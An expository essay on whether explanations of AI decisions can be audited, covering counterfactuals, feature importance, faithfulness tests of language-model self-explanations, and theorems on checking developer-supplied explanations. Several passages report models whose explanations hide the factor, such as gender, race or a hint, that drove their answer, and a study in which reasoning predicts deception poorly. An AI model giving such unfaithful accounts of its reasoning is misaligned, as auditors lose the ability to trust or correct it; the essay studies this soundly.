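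That is a worst case, but when Bilodeau and colleagues trained neural networks on real datasets, SHAP still did little better than guessing at whether increasing a feature would raise the output. LIME could do better on simple tabular data, but not on images. The researchers found the right answers by querying each model on 20 copies of an input that differed only in the feature of interest. An auditor with black-box access could do the same without using an explanation method.

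An explanation can save the auditor queries when the developer computes it. Suppose the bank tells the auditor only "yes" or "no". If a higher income never counts against an applicant, the auditor can repeatedly halve a range of incomes to find where the decision changes. Searching between £30,000 and £100,000 to the nearest £100 takes about ten queries. If the bank includes a counterfactual with its first answer, the auditor gets the same figure after one query. The bank can also use the model's internals to find that figure, as Wachter and colleagues did when they computed counterfactuals with the kind of optimiser used to train neural networks.

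Wachter and colleagues proposed counterfactual explanations for people who can't query the model, such as loan applicants. An applicant learns something from a counterfactual but can't follow it up with questions about other cases. Both applicant and auditor also have to trust the bank. An auditor can confirm with one query that an income of £45,000 gets the loan, but showing that no smaller change would be enough is much harder. *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* proves that even basic consistency checks on explanations can take a very large number of queries.

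### How many queries an honest explanation saves

In *XAudit*, Yadav, Moshkovitz and Chaudhuri (2022) worked out how much explanations help if the developer can be trusted. Their auditor wants to know whether a hidden model is sensitive to one feature, such as gender, meaning that two possible applicants who differ only in gender would get different decisions. The auditor knows the model's type but not its parameters, and each query returns a true decision with a true explanation. If the model is not sensitive to gender, the auditor must always answer "no". If more than a share ε of all pairs that differ only in gender get different decisions, the auditor must answer "yes" with probability at least 1 − δ.

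Without explanations, the auditor can test pairs at random. As in the earlier failure-rate calculation, about ln(1/δ)/ε pairs are enough to catch a model that treats a fraction ε of pairs differently, with confidence 1 − δ. Catching a model that treats one pair in 1,000 differently, with 95% confidence, takes about 3,000 pairs, or 6,000 queries.

| Type of model | Explanation with each answer | Queries in the worst case |
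|---|---|---|
| Any | None | Proportional to (1/ε) log(1/δ) |
| Linear | Nearest counterfactual | 1 |
| Linear, with *d* features | Anchor | Proportional to *d* log(1/ε), about as many as without explanations |
| Decision tree | Path through the tree | Proportional to the number of nodes |

The single query works because of the geometry of linear models. Such a model multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results and approves the applicant if the total exceeds a threshold. The shortest path from a rejected applicant to the boundary between rejection and approval is perpendicular to that boundary, so each feature changes in proportion to its weight. If the nearest approved applicant earns £2,000 more, owes £3,000 less and has the same gender, the weights for income, debt and gender are in the ratio 2 : −3 : 0, and gender doesn't affect the model's decision for any applicant.

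This depends on measuring distance in a straight line. With the distance that Wachter and colleagues suggest, the nearest counterfactual for a linear model usually changes only one feature, even though others may have large weights. The nearest change for the loan applicant did not change debts, although debts affect the score. The auditor and the developer would therefore have to agree in advance on which kind of counterfactual to use. The single query also reveals the relative size of every weight in the model, which is more than the auditor asked about. Yadav and colleagues acknowledge that this conflicts with keeping the model confidential.

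An anchor is a region around an application in which all or nearly all applications get the same decision. For example, a bank might report that it rejects everyone who earns less than £35,000 and owes more than £8,000. In the worst case, an anchor covers only applications whose outcome the auditor could already infer, so it saves no queries. But in an experiment with census data on income, typical anchors let the auditor estimate a linear model's weights more accurately with less than half the queries.

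A decision tree reaches its answer through a series of tests, such as whether income is above £35,000, and the explanation is the list of tests the input went through. The auditor looks for gender in the list and, if it isn't there, changes one of the values to send the next query down a different branch. Yadav and colleagues repeated this 1,000 times for each of several trees.

| Dataset and feature | Nodes in the deepest tree | Average queries with paths | Average queries with random testing |
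|---|---|---|---|
| Census income, gender | 1,158 | 10 | 160 |
| Forest cover, type of wilderness area | 4,196 | 2 | 9 |
| Credit default, sex | 1,030 | 54 | 905 |

All of these trees used the feature, so the averages measure how quickly an auditor can detect its use. A developer is more likely to claim that its model doesn't use gender. To be certain that this claim is true, the auditor has to see every path, and a tree with about 1,000 nodes has about 500 paths.

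The reduction in queries also depends on the auditor knowing that the model is linear or a tree. In a neural network, the boundary between "yes" and "no" can bend, so a counterfactual shows the boundary's direction only near one input. *XAudit* does not establish a comparable reduction for such models.

### Misreading feature importance

Regulators may be more interested in what matters to a model overall than in one person's case. Many explanation methods give every feature an importance score. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) distinguishes local scores, which depend on the input, from global ones, which describe the model as a whole. In *Technical Considerations for XAI in AI Governance*, Dandl, Ewald and colleagues (2025) warn that these scores can mislead people who overlook the technical details. Their example is a model that reads CVs and decides whom to invite to a job interview.

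Correlated features often cause problems for explanation methods. MCML (2025), a machine-learning research centre in Munich, compares two global methods. Permutation feature importance shuffles one feature among the applicants and measures how much worse the model's predictions become. Leave-one-covariate-out (LOCO) compares the model with one trained without the feature. The two methods measure different kinds of association, so they can give conflicting results for the same feature.

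Permutation importance can highlight a feature that is related to other features but not to the outcome. Suppose the hiring model predicts job performance from an aptitude test, and that coaching raises test scores without making anyone better at the job. A good model would subtract the effect of coaching from the test score. Shuffling the hours of coaching among applicants would spoil this correction, so coaching would get a high importance. A regulator would be wrong to conclude from this that coached applicants perform better or that the model favours them.

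LOCO can also produce the opposite mistake and miss a feature that the model uses. Suppose an employer wants junior staff, and nearly all applicants have worked continuously since they were 22. The model subtracts half a point for each year of experience and another half point for each year of age above 22. A new model trained without age can subtract a full point for each year of experience and rank almost everyone as before, so age gets an importance close to zero. But under the original model, an applicant who took a ten-year career break scores five points lower than a younger one with the same experience.

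Now suppose the employer switches to the new model. Changing an applicant's age no longer has any effect, but older applicants still get fewer invitations because they tend to have more experience. Whether age is "important" to this model depends on the definition. *Rule of Thumb* (2026) proposes counting a feature as important if knowing it helps to predict the system's output, even if changing the feature wouldn't affect that output. By this definition, age could be important to a model that does not take it as an input.

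| What the regulator wants to know | How to find out | Answer for the original model | Answer for the new model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does age itself affect the decision? | Change only the age and query again | Yes | No |
| Do older applicants get fewer invitations? | Compare invitation rates by age | Yes | Yes |
| Could the employer do without age? | Train a model without it and compare | Yes | It already does |

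Only the last of these questions requires more than black-box access. An auditor with a suitable sample of applicants can answer the other two by querying the model, without importance scores.

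## Do a language model's explanations of itself predict what it will do?

Unlike an explanation that LIME computes from a model's answers, a self-explanation might contain information that those answers don't, because the model that writes it also made the decision. The claim by Nejadgholi and colleagues that plain-language explanations supply access and verification depends on self-explanations containing this extra information. Researchers can test whether they do by checking whether someone who reads a model's explanation of one answer gets better at predicting its other answers.

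### The prediction test

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, ran this test on 18 language models from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3, GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families. One set of questions was about staff turnover.

1. The model under test reads a description of an employee, predicts whether she will soon leave the company, and explains its prediction.
2. The researchers pick another employee from the same dataset, whose record differs in one or two features, such as length of service.
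3. A different language model, the predictor, sees both descriptions and the first answer. It guesses what the model under test will answer about the second employee.
4. The predictor guesses again, this time with the explanation.
5. The model under test answers the second question, and the researchers score both guesses.

They did this for 7,000 pairs of questions, 1,000 from each of seven datasets. Three datasets were medical, three concerned staff turnover, income and bank marketing, and one was about whom a self-driving car with failed brakes should hit. Every question had two possible answers. The researchers averaged the results over five predictors, which included GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash.

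For the six datasets other than the car dilemmas, the researchers took the second case from the dataset instead of inventing one. Five of the six hold real records, and the one on staff turnover is synthetic. An earlier method that changed one feature automatically had produced impossible people, such as a woman in her thirties who went through menopause after 40. Asking about a second case also makes the test harder to pass by accident. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) calls this kind of test counterfactual simulation. In forward simulation, by contrast, the predictor guesses the answer to the same question that the explanation is about, so an explanation can succeed just by revealing the answer.

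The score is the normalized simulatability gain:

gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without).

If accuracy rises from 0.70 to 0.79, the gain is 0.09/0.30 = 0.30, so the explanations removed 30% of the predictor's errors. A gain of 1 means they removed all the errors, and a negative gain means they added some.

### How much the explanations helped

Explanations from all 18 models improved the predictions. Accuracy rose by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, a normalized gain of 11% to 37%. The table's last column shows how often all five predictors guessed wrong after reading the explanation.

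| Model | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation | Normalized gain | All five predictors wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3, 0.6 billion parameters | 65.7% | 69.5% | 11.0% | 15.1% |
| Qwen 3, 32 billion | 71.2% | 81.4% | 35.6% | 7.4% |
| Gemma 3, 27 billion | 71.0% | 81.1% | 34.9% | 6.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.5% | 82.1% | 34.7% | 7.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0% | 81.4% | 28.4% | 6.4% |
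| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.6% | 79.7% | 28.4% | 7.8% |

The experiments date from January 2026, and the companies have since released stronger models. It is hard to guess from these results whether the newer models explain themselves better. The gain rose with every increase in size within the Qwen family, but showed no clear trend among the GPT-5, Claude and Gemini models.

The gain varied widely by subject. It averaged 42.8% for diabetes and 6.0% for the car dilemmas, where explanations from all four Gemma models made the predictions worse. On a separate set of questions about social stereotypes, the gain was 9.4% for the larger Qwen model in the table and 2.9% for the Gemma model. Two sets of questions are limited evidence, but they are the closest in the study to the discrimination claims that regulators often want to check.

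### Did the explanations contain anything an outsider lacked?

An explanation could help a predictor without revealing anything about the model that wrote it. For example, any sensible remarks about why employees leave might help the predictor. To test this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a model in another family that had given the same answer to the same question.

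In one case, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that a saleswoman would soon leave her job. GPT-5.2's explanation stressed that she had been there less than two years, while Sonnet's stressed her low salary for someone of her age and education. A second woman had a postgraduate degree and three to five years' service. GPT-5.2 predicted that she would stay, and Sonnet predicted that she would leave. All five predictors correctly predicted each model's answer about the second woman when they had read that model's own explanation, and got it wrong when they had read the other model's.

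Such clear cases were unusual. Averaged within each model family, the gain was 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points higher with a model's own explanations than with other models' explanations. For the GPT-5 models, for example, it was 35.9% with their own and 31.7% with other models'. The difference appeared in all five families, including Gemma 3, whose models don't write out reasoning before they answer, so it can't come only from a model's access to its own written reasoning.

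The result weakly supports the case for access, because self-explanations carry some information that an outside model's explanations lack. But the outside explanations achieved about nine-tenths of the gain, and the remainder is roughly one extra correct prediction in every 100. The outside explanations also came from models explaining their own answer to a single question. An auditor who had studied the model through hundreds of queries might write a better explanation, but the experiment didn't include such an auditor.

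An auditor with black-box access could instead ask the model the second question directly. Self-explanations are more useful when there are too many similar cases to try. They could also help when the model's answer is an action, since an auditor may not want to test an agent by letting it act on a live database.

### Explanations that mislead

For verification, the average gain matters less than how far an auditor can trust a single explanation. Mayne and colleagues call an explanation highly misleading if all five predictors guess wrong after reading it. About 5% to 15% of explanations were highly misleading, depending on the model, and for GPT-5.2 the figure was about 8%. The definition ignores what the predictors guessed beforehand, so in some of these cases they would have been wrong anyway. But an auditor who consulted several predictors would get no warning, because they would all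 agree on the wrong answer.

One of GPT-5.2's misleading explanations concerned a car that could either continue into a concrete barrier, killing the four men inside, or swerve and kill four women who were crossing on a red signal. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, and explained that keeping to the current path is generally better than swerving. The researchers then swapped the genders. A model that followed the stated principle would have continued again, but GPT-5.2 chose to swerve. Claude Opus 4.5 gave a similar explanation and made the same switch. Both models chose the option that killed the men both times, and neither explanation mentioned gender. Each model answered each question only once, so chance may have affected the results.

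In another case, Claude Sonnet 4.5 predicted that a white, never-married woman in an executive job earned more than $50,000 in 1994. Its explanation discussed her occupation, sex, age and education. When the researchers changed her to a Black, divorced woman in the same job, the prediction reversed, although the explanation had mentioned neither race nor marital status. An auditor using that explanation to check a claim that the system ignores race would have been misled, or at least not alerted. Across the income questions, however, misleading explanations were more common when education changed, but not when race, sex or age did, so the models may simply have been bad at describing how they weighed the more relevant facts.

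These examples also suggest that an auditor can use a model's self-explanation as a source of claims to test, even if the explanation is too unreliable to count as evidence for them. GPT-5.2's principle implied a definite answer to the swapped question, and one query showed that the model gave a different one.

### Who reads the explanation

All five predictors were language models, and explanations helped the weaker ones more. The three weaker predictors improved by 11 to 12 percentage points when they saw explanations. GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash, which did better without explanations and answered a smaller sample, improved by only about 5. Without explanations, the predictors often expected the answer to change when it stayed the same, and part of the gain came from making this mistake less often. Stronger predictors make it less often even without explanations.

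People may benefit less. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, asked 28 people to predict GPT-4's answers to yes-or-no questions that needed some general knowledge. Their accuracy was 61.4% without explanations and 63.4% when they saw GPT-4's explanation of a related answer, a difference of 14 correct predictions in 700, which could easily be chance. Their average confidence, on a scale from 1 to 5, rose from 3.21 to 4.38. An auditor who became that much more confident with almost no gain in accuracy would be worse off than with no explanation. Some participants changed a correct prediction to a wrong one because of a persuasive detail. One read an explanation that compared mail carriers with more dangerous jobs, and concluded that GPT-4 would judge police officers to be in danger.

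On the same kind of task, weak language models acting as judges gained about 30 percentage points, and stronger ones gained about 15. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* uses a trained model in place of human readers, on the grounds that such scores correlate with people's ratings of how useful an explanation is. But in Hong and Roth's study, the model judge and the human participants made the same prediction only about 60% of the time, so gains measured with one may not hold for the other.

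A language model may also ignore the explanation. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) asked language models to predict the labels that a classifier would give to texts. On several datasets, the predictors matched the classifier more than 70% of the time from only the task and the label names, and explanations changed their predictions little. The researchers suspect that the predictors mostly solved the task themselves. When they hid the label names to prevent this, the best-scoring "explanation" revealed the names but nothing about how the classifier worked. The predictors had at most 15 billion parameters and did not reason before answering, so stronger ones might behave differently.

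Subtracting the accuracy without explanations, as Mayne and colleagues do, removes the credit for solving the task, but it can't show whether a small gain comes from a poor explanation or an inattentive reader. It also lowers the gain when a model becomes easier to predict without explanations, as *Self-CTRL* (2026) describes. In that paper, training a model to behave as its explanations said raised predictors' accuracy without explanations from 73.0% to 78.5%. In the worked example, if accuracy without an explanation rose from 0.70 to 0.76 and accuracy with one stayed at 0.79, the gain would fall from 0.30 to 0.125, although readers of the explanation could predict the model just as well as before. A regulator who required a minimum gain could therefore penalise developers for making their models more predictable.

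### Asking the model what would change its answer

An auditor doesn't need a predictor if they ask the model for a counterfactual, as in the loan example. In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026) asked ten models to classify a text, make the smallest edit that would reverse their classification, and classify the edited version. An explanation counts as faithful here if the classification does reverse. One task was to decide whether a film review was positive, and the other whether one statement follows from another.

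| Model | Reversals, film reviews | Reversals, statements |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 1 billion parameters | 4.2% | 19.8% |
| Llama 3, 70 billion | 89.3% | 88.5% |
| Qwen 2.5, 1.5 billion | 12.4% | 51.4% |
| Qwen 2.5, 72 billion | 87.3% | 93.6% |

Each doubling in model size was associated with a rise of about 12 percentage points. Larger models were also more likely to edit the words that people had marked as the reason for the classification.

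Still, a model can score high with little information about itself. Anyone can turn a bad review into a good one by replacing "dull" with "engaging", and that edit would work on almost any competent classifier. The study did not test whether one model's edits would reverse another model's classification equally often, the comparison that made the employee example informative.

The prompt also affected the results. In one version, the model first listed the words behind its classification and then changed only those. This usually produced smaller edits that fitted the human markings better, so the explanations looked more convincing. For the Qwen model with 32 billion parameters, the match between its edits to film reviews and the human markings rose from 0.43 to 0.60, while the share of successful reversals fell from 92% to 82%. Kalyvas and colleagues conclude that this kind of prompt lowers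 faithfulness, but their detailed figures are more mixed. Reversals were more common than with the plain prompt in 11 of 20 comparisons and less common in nine, including all six for the three largest Qwen models. An auditor would therefore be unwise to judge a prompt by how sensible its explanations look.

### Reasoning that leaves out a hint

Much of the evidence against self-explanations comes from a different kind of test, which looks at the chain of thought. Researchers put a hint in a question, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours a certain answer. If the model switches to that answer, they check whether its reasoning acknowledges the hint, and the score is the share of switches where it does. *CRoS* (2026) uses a recent version in which the hints point to wrong answers on questions the model otherwise gets right, so it is more likely that the hint caused the switch.

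This test gave discouraging results in 2025, when Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%, according to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026). Young tested 12 reasoning models with public weights on 498 questions and six types of hint. Acknowledgment rates ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A model's family and training predicted its rate better than its size did. Three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart, so the exact figures depend on how the reasoning is judged.

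Young also searched for words that acknowledged the hint, and found them in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers. An auditor who sees only final answers would miss most of the acknowledgements. Mayne and colleagues, however, found that the Qwen 3 models' final explanations helped predictors more than their reasoning did, probably because the prompt asked the model to discuss the factors behind its decision. The explanations were also much shorter than the reasoning, averaging 135 words compared with 722, so the relevant parts were easier to find.

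### Omission and unfaithfulness

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that the hint test confuses an unfaithful explanation with an incomplete one. Any explanation in words has to leave out most of a model's computation, and it may leave out the hint. They applied other tests to reasoning that had failed the hint test. In one they replaced the whole text with three dots to see whether the answer changed, and in another they trained the model to forget individual steps. For some models, more than half of the failed cases passed one of these tests, so the reasoning had contributed to the answer even though it didn't mention the hint.

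They also sampled the reasoning repeatedly. When a small Gemma model was given the professor's hint, there was a close to 90% chance that at least one of 16 samples mentioned it. An auditor could therefore ask for many explanations and follow up any factor that appears in even one. But extra samples made little difference when the hint was hidden in the formatting, and leaving out the deciding factor is a serious fault in an audit. If a bank's model rejects applicants because of their postcode, an explanation that omits the postcode can't verify a claim about how the bank decides, even if everything else in it is accurate.

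*Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) reviews earlier work which found that a model's written reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to perform the task, and that on other questions the model may keep writing long after it has settled on an answer. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) therefore proposes measuring whether the information that determines the answer passes through the written reasoning or bypasses it. Unlike a hint test, this measure would not have to be redesigned for each kind of shortcut. Mayne and colleagues also criticize hint tests because newer models increasingly resist the hints. The tests work only when a hint sways the model, so they have less and less to measure.

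### Do these tests suit self-explanations at all?

The position paper *From Plausible to Actionable* goes further, arguing that existing faithfulness tests don't suit self-explanations. Most of these tests change the input and check whether the output changes. But a language model can give different answers to the same question, so a changed answer may be due to chance. It can also react to trivial differences in wording, such as a missing comma. And if a tester deletes the words that an explanation cites, the model may answer from general knowledge or react to the unnatural text.

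Mayne and colleagues' test meets some of these objections. Their cases are mostly real records, so damaged text is not a problem. The gain for the larger Qwen model stayed between 26% and 30% with three versions of the prompt on three datasets. To measure the effect of chance, they put the same questions to two models many times and calculated the best possible gain for a predictor that always knew the model's most likely answer. That limit was 78% for Qwen and 91% for Gemma, compared with actual gains of about 35%. Inconsistent answers therefore explain some, but not most, of the shortfall.

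The position paper also argues that a model has no access to the process behind its answers, so a self-explanation is unlikely to be genuine introspection. The small advantage of a model's own explanations over substitutes is evidence against the strongest form of this view. The paper recommends judging explanations by whether they help people make better decisions, and treating them as arguments for a person to evaluate. Explanations still need to be faithful, because, as the paper accepts, nobody can safely act on an unfaithful one.

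### Models with a reason to mislead

None of the models Mayne and colleagues studied had an obvious reason to misreport how it decided. The researchers leave open how their results relate to cases where a model has one, and warn that an average gain may not provide enough assurance where safety depends on the worst case. The questions were also short, with two possible answers, and most were based on a table of about ten features. An AI agent that spends a day on a software project makes thousands of choices that don't fit this format, and measuring the gain for free-form text is still an open problem.

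*Think Before You Lie* (2026) offers some evidence that a model's reasoning predicts deception less reliably than honesty. A Gemma model with 27 billion parameters reasoned about whether to recommend honesty or deception in situations where honesty could have bad consequences. Another model, Gemini 3 Flash, tried to predict the recommendation from the part of the reasoning that came before Gemma revealed its decision. It was right about 97% of the time when Gemma recommended honesty, but only 53% of the time when Gemma recommended deception, even after reading nearly 1,000 words.

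The sample contained equal numbers of deceptive and honest cases, so at those rates a prediction of deception would be right about 95% of the time, and a prediction of honesty only about 67%. An auditor who finds signs of deception in a model's reasoning should take them seriously, but reasoning that looks honest is weak evidence that the model will be honest. Gemma had no instruction to hide anything from its reader, and a model trying to hide something would presumably be harder to predict.

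## Can an outsider check an explanation that the developer supplies?

A developer may also have a reason to mislead. The bank in the loan example has so far sent only explanations it computed properly, but developers can produce explanations that make their models look better than they are. In *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, Popoola and Sheppard (2026) survey more than 300 publications and conclude that methods for explaining a finished model can't certify that its reasoning is fair. A recipient who doesn't trust the developer has to compare the explanation with other evidence, usually the model's other decisions.

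### One person with one explanation

In *The Bouncer Problem*, Le Merrer and Trédan (2019) compare a rejected customer with a guest turned away from a nightclub. The bouncer rejects the guest because of his skin colour but blames his white shoes. The guest can confirm that his shoes are white and that he was turned away, but he can't tell whether the bouncer turns away everyone in white shoes, as the explanation implies.

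A person who has only one decision and one explanation can never detect such a lie, because many different rules could have produced that decision. Half of all possible yes-or-no rules that ignore skin colour would have kept this guest out, so his case alone can't show that the bouncer's rule took skin colour into account.

Guests who share their results can do better by testing pairs, like the auditor who checked whether a model used gender. A discriminating rule always treats at least one pair of possible guests differently even though they are alike in every legitimate respect, but finding such a pair may take many attempts. Le Merrer and Trédan trained 30 small neural networks on data about 1,000 German bank customers, then swapped sensitive features between customers. Swapping only sex and marital status reversed an average of 0.27% of credit decisions, while also swapping employment,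 age and foreign status reversed 4.25%. They estimate that a tester would need 2,555 pairs in the first case and 160 in the second to be 99% confident of finding a reversal, although the average rates imply about 1,700 and 106.

This test compares only decisions, so it would work equally well if the bank gave no explanation. As with self-explanations, a stated reason can still suggest what to test.

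### Pooling decisions and explanations

In *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, Robi Bhattacharjee and Ulrike von Luxburg work out how many cases a regulator or a group of users would have to pool to check a developer's explanations. They treat a local explanation of a model *f* at an input *x* as a region *R*<sub>*x*</sub> around *x* and a simple rule *g*<sub>*x*</sub> that should match the model there. In the anchor from the loan example, the region contains everyone who earns less than £35,000 and owes more than £8,000, and the rule is "reject". With LIME and gradient-based methods, the region is roughly a ball around the input, and the rule is a linear formula.

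The *local loss* of an explanation is the share of people in its region for whom the rule and the model disagree:

*L*(*x*) = Pr[*g*<sub>*x*</sub>(*x*′) ≠ *f*(*x*′) | *x*′ in *R*<sub>*x*</sub>],

where *x*′ is a random member of the population. The auditor chooses a threshold γ for an unacceptable local loss, such as 10%. The *explainability loss* is then the share of people whose explanations reach it:

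*L*<sub>γ</sub> = Pr[*L*(*x*) ≥ γ].

The *locality*, λ, is the smallest share of the population that any explanation's region contains. A low λ means that at least one explanation applies to very few people.

The auditor receives *n* randomly sampled inputs, with the model's decision and the developer's explanation for each, and has to estimate the explainability loss. The estimate *A* counts as accurate if

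*L*<sub>γ(1+ε₁)</sub> − ε₂ ≤ *A* ≤ *L*<sub>γ(1−ε₁)</sub> + ε₂,

so ε₁ allows some slack in the threshold and ε₂ some slack in the share of people.

The lower bound (Theorem 4.1) applies when ε₁ and ε₂ are below 1/48, γ is below 1/3 and λ is below ε₂². It also requires a mild condition on the population, which holds if, for example, one feature is a continuous measurement such as weight. Write ε for the larger of ε₁ and ε₂. For every auditing method there are a model and a set of explanations with locality λ such that, if

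*n* ≤ *c*₀ / (ε λ<sup>1 − *c*₁ε</sup>),

the estimate is inaccurate with probability at least 1/3. Here *c*₀ and *c*₁ are fixed positive constants. In words, the number of cases an auditor needs can grow almost in proportion to 1/λ, even when each explanation is just a box with one decision for everyone inside.

The upper bound (Theorem 4.2) shows that an auditor can always succeed with a number of cases of order

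1/ε₂² + 1/(λγ²ε₁²),

ignoring logarithmic factors. The auditor splits the sample in two and tests the explanations from one part against the decisions in the other. This number also grows in proportion to 1/λ, so locality largely determines how hard the audit is.

### An example with 20 features

Suppose each applicant has 20 features, spread evenly and independently between 0 and 1, and an explanation covers a box that spans half the range of each feature. A random applicant falls inside the box with probability (1/2)<sup>20</sup>, or about one in a million. The auditor would therefore need about a million other applicants to expect one in the box, and about 100 million to expect a hundred.

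The theorem guarantees failure only for much smaller samples. With the proof's constants, 1/2592 and 8, and both tolerances set to 0.01, the formula above gives a lower bound of about 13,000 cases. The version in the appendix omits the ε in the denominator, which gives only about 130. With γ = 0.1, the upper bound is on the order of a trillion cases. The million from the simple calculation lies between the two bounds, and neither shows that it is the exact requirement.

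The rate of growth is clearer than the exact number of cases. Each extra feature halves the share of people in the box and multiplies the lower bound by about 1.9. At 40 features, the formula that includes ε gives about 4.6 billion cases.

Sometimes an explanation can be accurate only if it covers very few people. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg describe a simple model whose inputs lie on three concentric spheres. The model gives one decision on the middle sphere and the opposite decision on the other two. For any point on the outer sphere, a linear rule that applies within a ball either disagrees with the model at least a sixth of the time or covers at most 3<sup>1−*d*</sup> of the population, where *d* is the number of features. With 20 features, that limit is about one person in 1.2 billion.

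But a region can be large even when there are many features, as long as it restricts only a few of them. If 5% of the bank's applicants earn less than £35,000 and owe more than £8,000, a sample of 2,000 applicants should contain about 100 of them. If the bank told each of them that it rejects everyone in that group, a single approval among them would disprove the claim. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg accept that anchors can be useful and auditable for tables with few features, but are more pessimistic about images, where explanations tend to be specific to one picture.

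### What makes the check so hard

An auditor can find some overlap with far fewer than a million cases. In the 20-feature example, a sample of about 1,000 applicants should contain one who falls inside another's box, because the sample has about a million ordered pairs. A sample of 32,000 should contain about 1,000 such overlaps, which is enough for a rough estimate of the average local loss.

However, an average local loss of 5% could mean either that every explanation is slightly inaccurate or that one applicant in 20 received an explanation with no connection to the model. The explainability loss distinguishes these cases, but the auditor may need data on many people in the same region to estimate it. The proof of the lower bound uses models for which data on fewer people per region gives the auditor no information.

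The auditor in this framework also can't choose the inputs. A group of users has only its members' own cases, but an auditor with ordinary black-box access could invent 300 applicants inside one box and query the model on each. If the rule matched the model every time, the auditor could be 95% confident that the local loss was below 1%, however small the box. This test would largely solve the million-case problem, but the auditor would need to know the box's limits and what real applicants inside it look like, and the developer would have to answer the test queries with the real model.

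An outsider checking an explanation may need to know the population of applicants as well as the model. Bressan, Brukhim and colleagues (2026) study how to estimate the average decision in the neighbourhood of each input in *Learning Conditional Averages*, and their results apply directly to auditing anchors. They confirm that many small, separate neighbourhoods require a large sample. They also prove that the task can be impossible even for someone who knows every decision the model would make, because the averages also depend on the population, which that person doesn't know.

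Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg conclude that the only option is a third-party auditor with more access to the model, possibly including its parameters or training data. Bressan and colleagues' result is a reason to give the auditor data about the population as well.

An explanation must pass the check to be trusted, but passing isn't enough. Its rules could match the model's decisions closely and still mislead people in some other way. The proofs in *ExpProof* don't remove this problem, because they can't show that the model itself is honest.

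### Explanations that no decision could contradict

The two theorems don't cover methods based on Shapley values, such as SHAP, because these provide neither a definite region nor a rule to test inside it. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) presents a broader analysis that includes them. The analysis starts with all the models the recipient considers possible and keeps those that give the observed decision. It then keeps only the models that would also receive the same explanation. The explanation is informative if this last step rules out some pattern of decisions on other inputs.

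Many explanations fail this test. Suppose the bank reports SHAP values for one applicant, and the auditor knows only that the model is a decision tree of unknown size. For any decisions the auditor observes in a finite random sample of other applicants, some tree fits them all and has exactly the reported SHAP values, so the auditor can't use those decisions to prove the bank wrong. Explanations for more applicants don't help, because a large enough tree can fit those too.

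| Explanation | Uninformative if the model could be | Informative if |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Any differentiable function | The gradient is limited in size and can't change quickly |
| SHAP values | A decision tree of any depth | The tree's depth is limited |
| Anchor that holds for most of its region | A decision tree of any depth | The tree's depth is limited, or the anchor holds for the whole region |
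| Counterfactual that may not be the nearest | A decision tree of any depth | The tree's depth is limited, or the counterfactual is guaranteed to be the nearest |

If an anchor holds without exception, the bank must make the same decision for everyone who meets its conditions. If a counterfactual is guaranteed to be the nearest case with a different decision, everyone closer to the applicant must get the same decision as the applicant. A single contrary case would refute either claim. In practice, developers find counterfactuals with search methods that don't guarantee the nearest one.

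Günther and colleagues use a strict standard, under which an auditor may exclude a model only with certainty. If a bank said that it rejects 95% of the people in a region, but 400 of a random sample of 1,000 of them were approved, any statistician would reject the bank's figure. A very complicated decision tree could still fit both the figure and the sample, so the auditor could not exclude it under the strict standard. Günther and colleagues leave a standard based on high probability to future research. They recommend that developers supply further information with an explanation, such as how complex or stable the model is, but an auditor would have to verify that information too.

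### A limit on complete explanations

Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, prove that four conditions can't all hold, whatever explanation method is used: the AI works in a complex environment, it performs well, people can interpret its explanations, and the explanations are completely faithful. An explanation is completely faithful here if a fixed program could use it to calculate the probability of every possible output, to any precision.

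They measure the complexity of an output *y* for an input *x* by *C*(*y* | *x*), the length of the shortest program that produces *y* from *x*. The model's performance is better when it gives the correct output a higher probability *Q*(*y* | *x*), which makes −log *Q*(*y* | *x*) smaller. To be interpretable, an explanation must at least be short enough to read. If it has |*e*| characters, each taking up to *B* bits, then

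−log *Q*(*y* | *x*) + *B*|*e*| + 2 log(*B*|*e*| + 1) ≥ *C*(*y* | *x*) + *c*,

where *c* is a constant that doesn't depend on the AI or the input.

A completely faithful explanation can serve as part of a compressed description of the output. Anyone who can calculate the model's probabilities from the explanation needs only about −log *Q*(*y* | *x*) more bits to identify *y*. Together, the explanation and those bits can't be shorter than the shortest program that produces *y* by more than a constant. Suppose the shortest program for an image has a million bits, and identifying the image from the model's probabilities takes 400,000 bits. Leaving aside the constant, the explanation needs about 600,000 bits, or 86,000 characters of plain English text, which would fill nearly 30 pages.

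For a bank's decisions, the theorem is much less restrictive. A program can contain the output it has to produce, so *C*(*y* | *x*) is never much larger than the output. The inequality therefore sets no meaningful minimum length for an explanation of a single "yes" or "no". The minimum can be large if one explanation has to reproduce a million decisions, or account for the model's internal values as well as its answer. Nobody can calculate *C*(*y* | *x*) in general, so an auditor can't use the inequality to find the minimum for a particular system.

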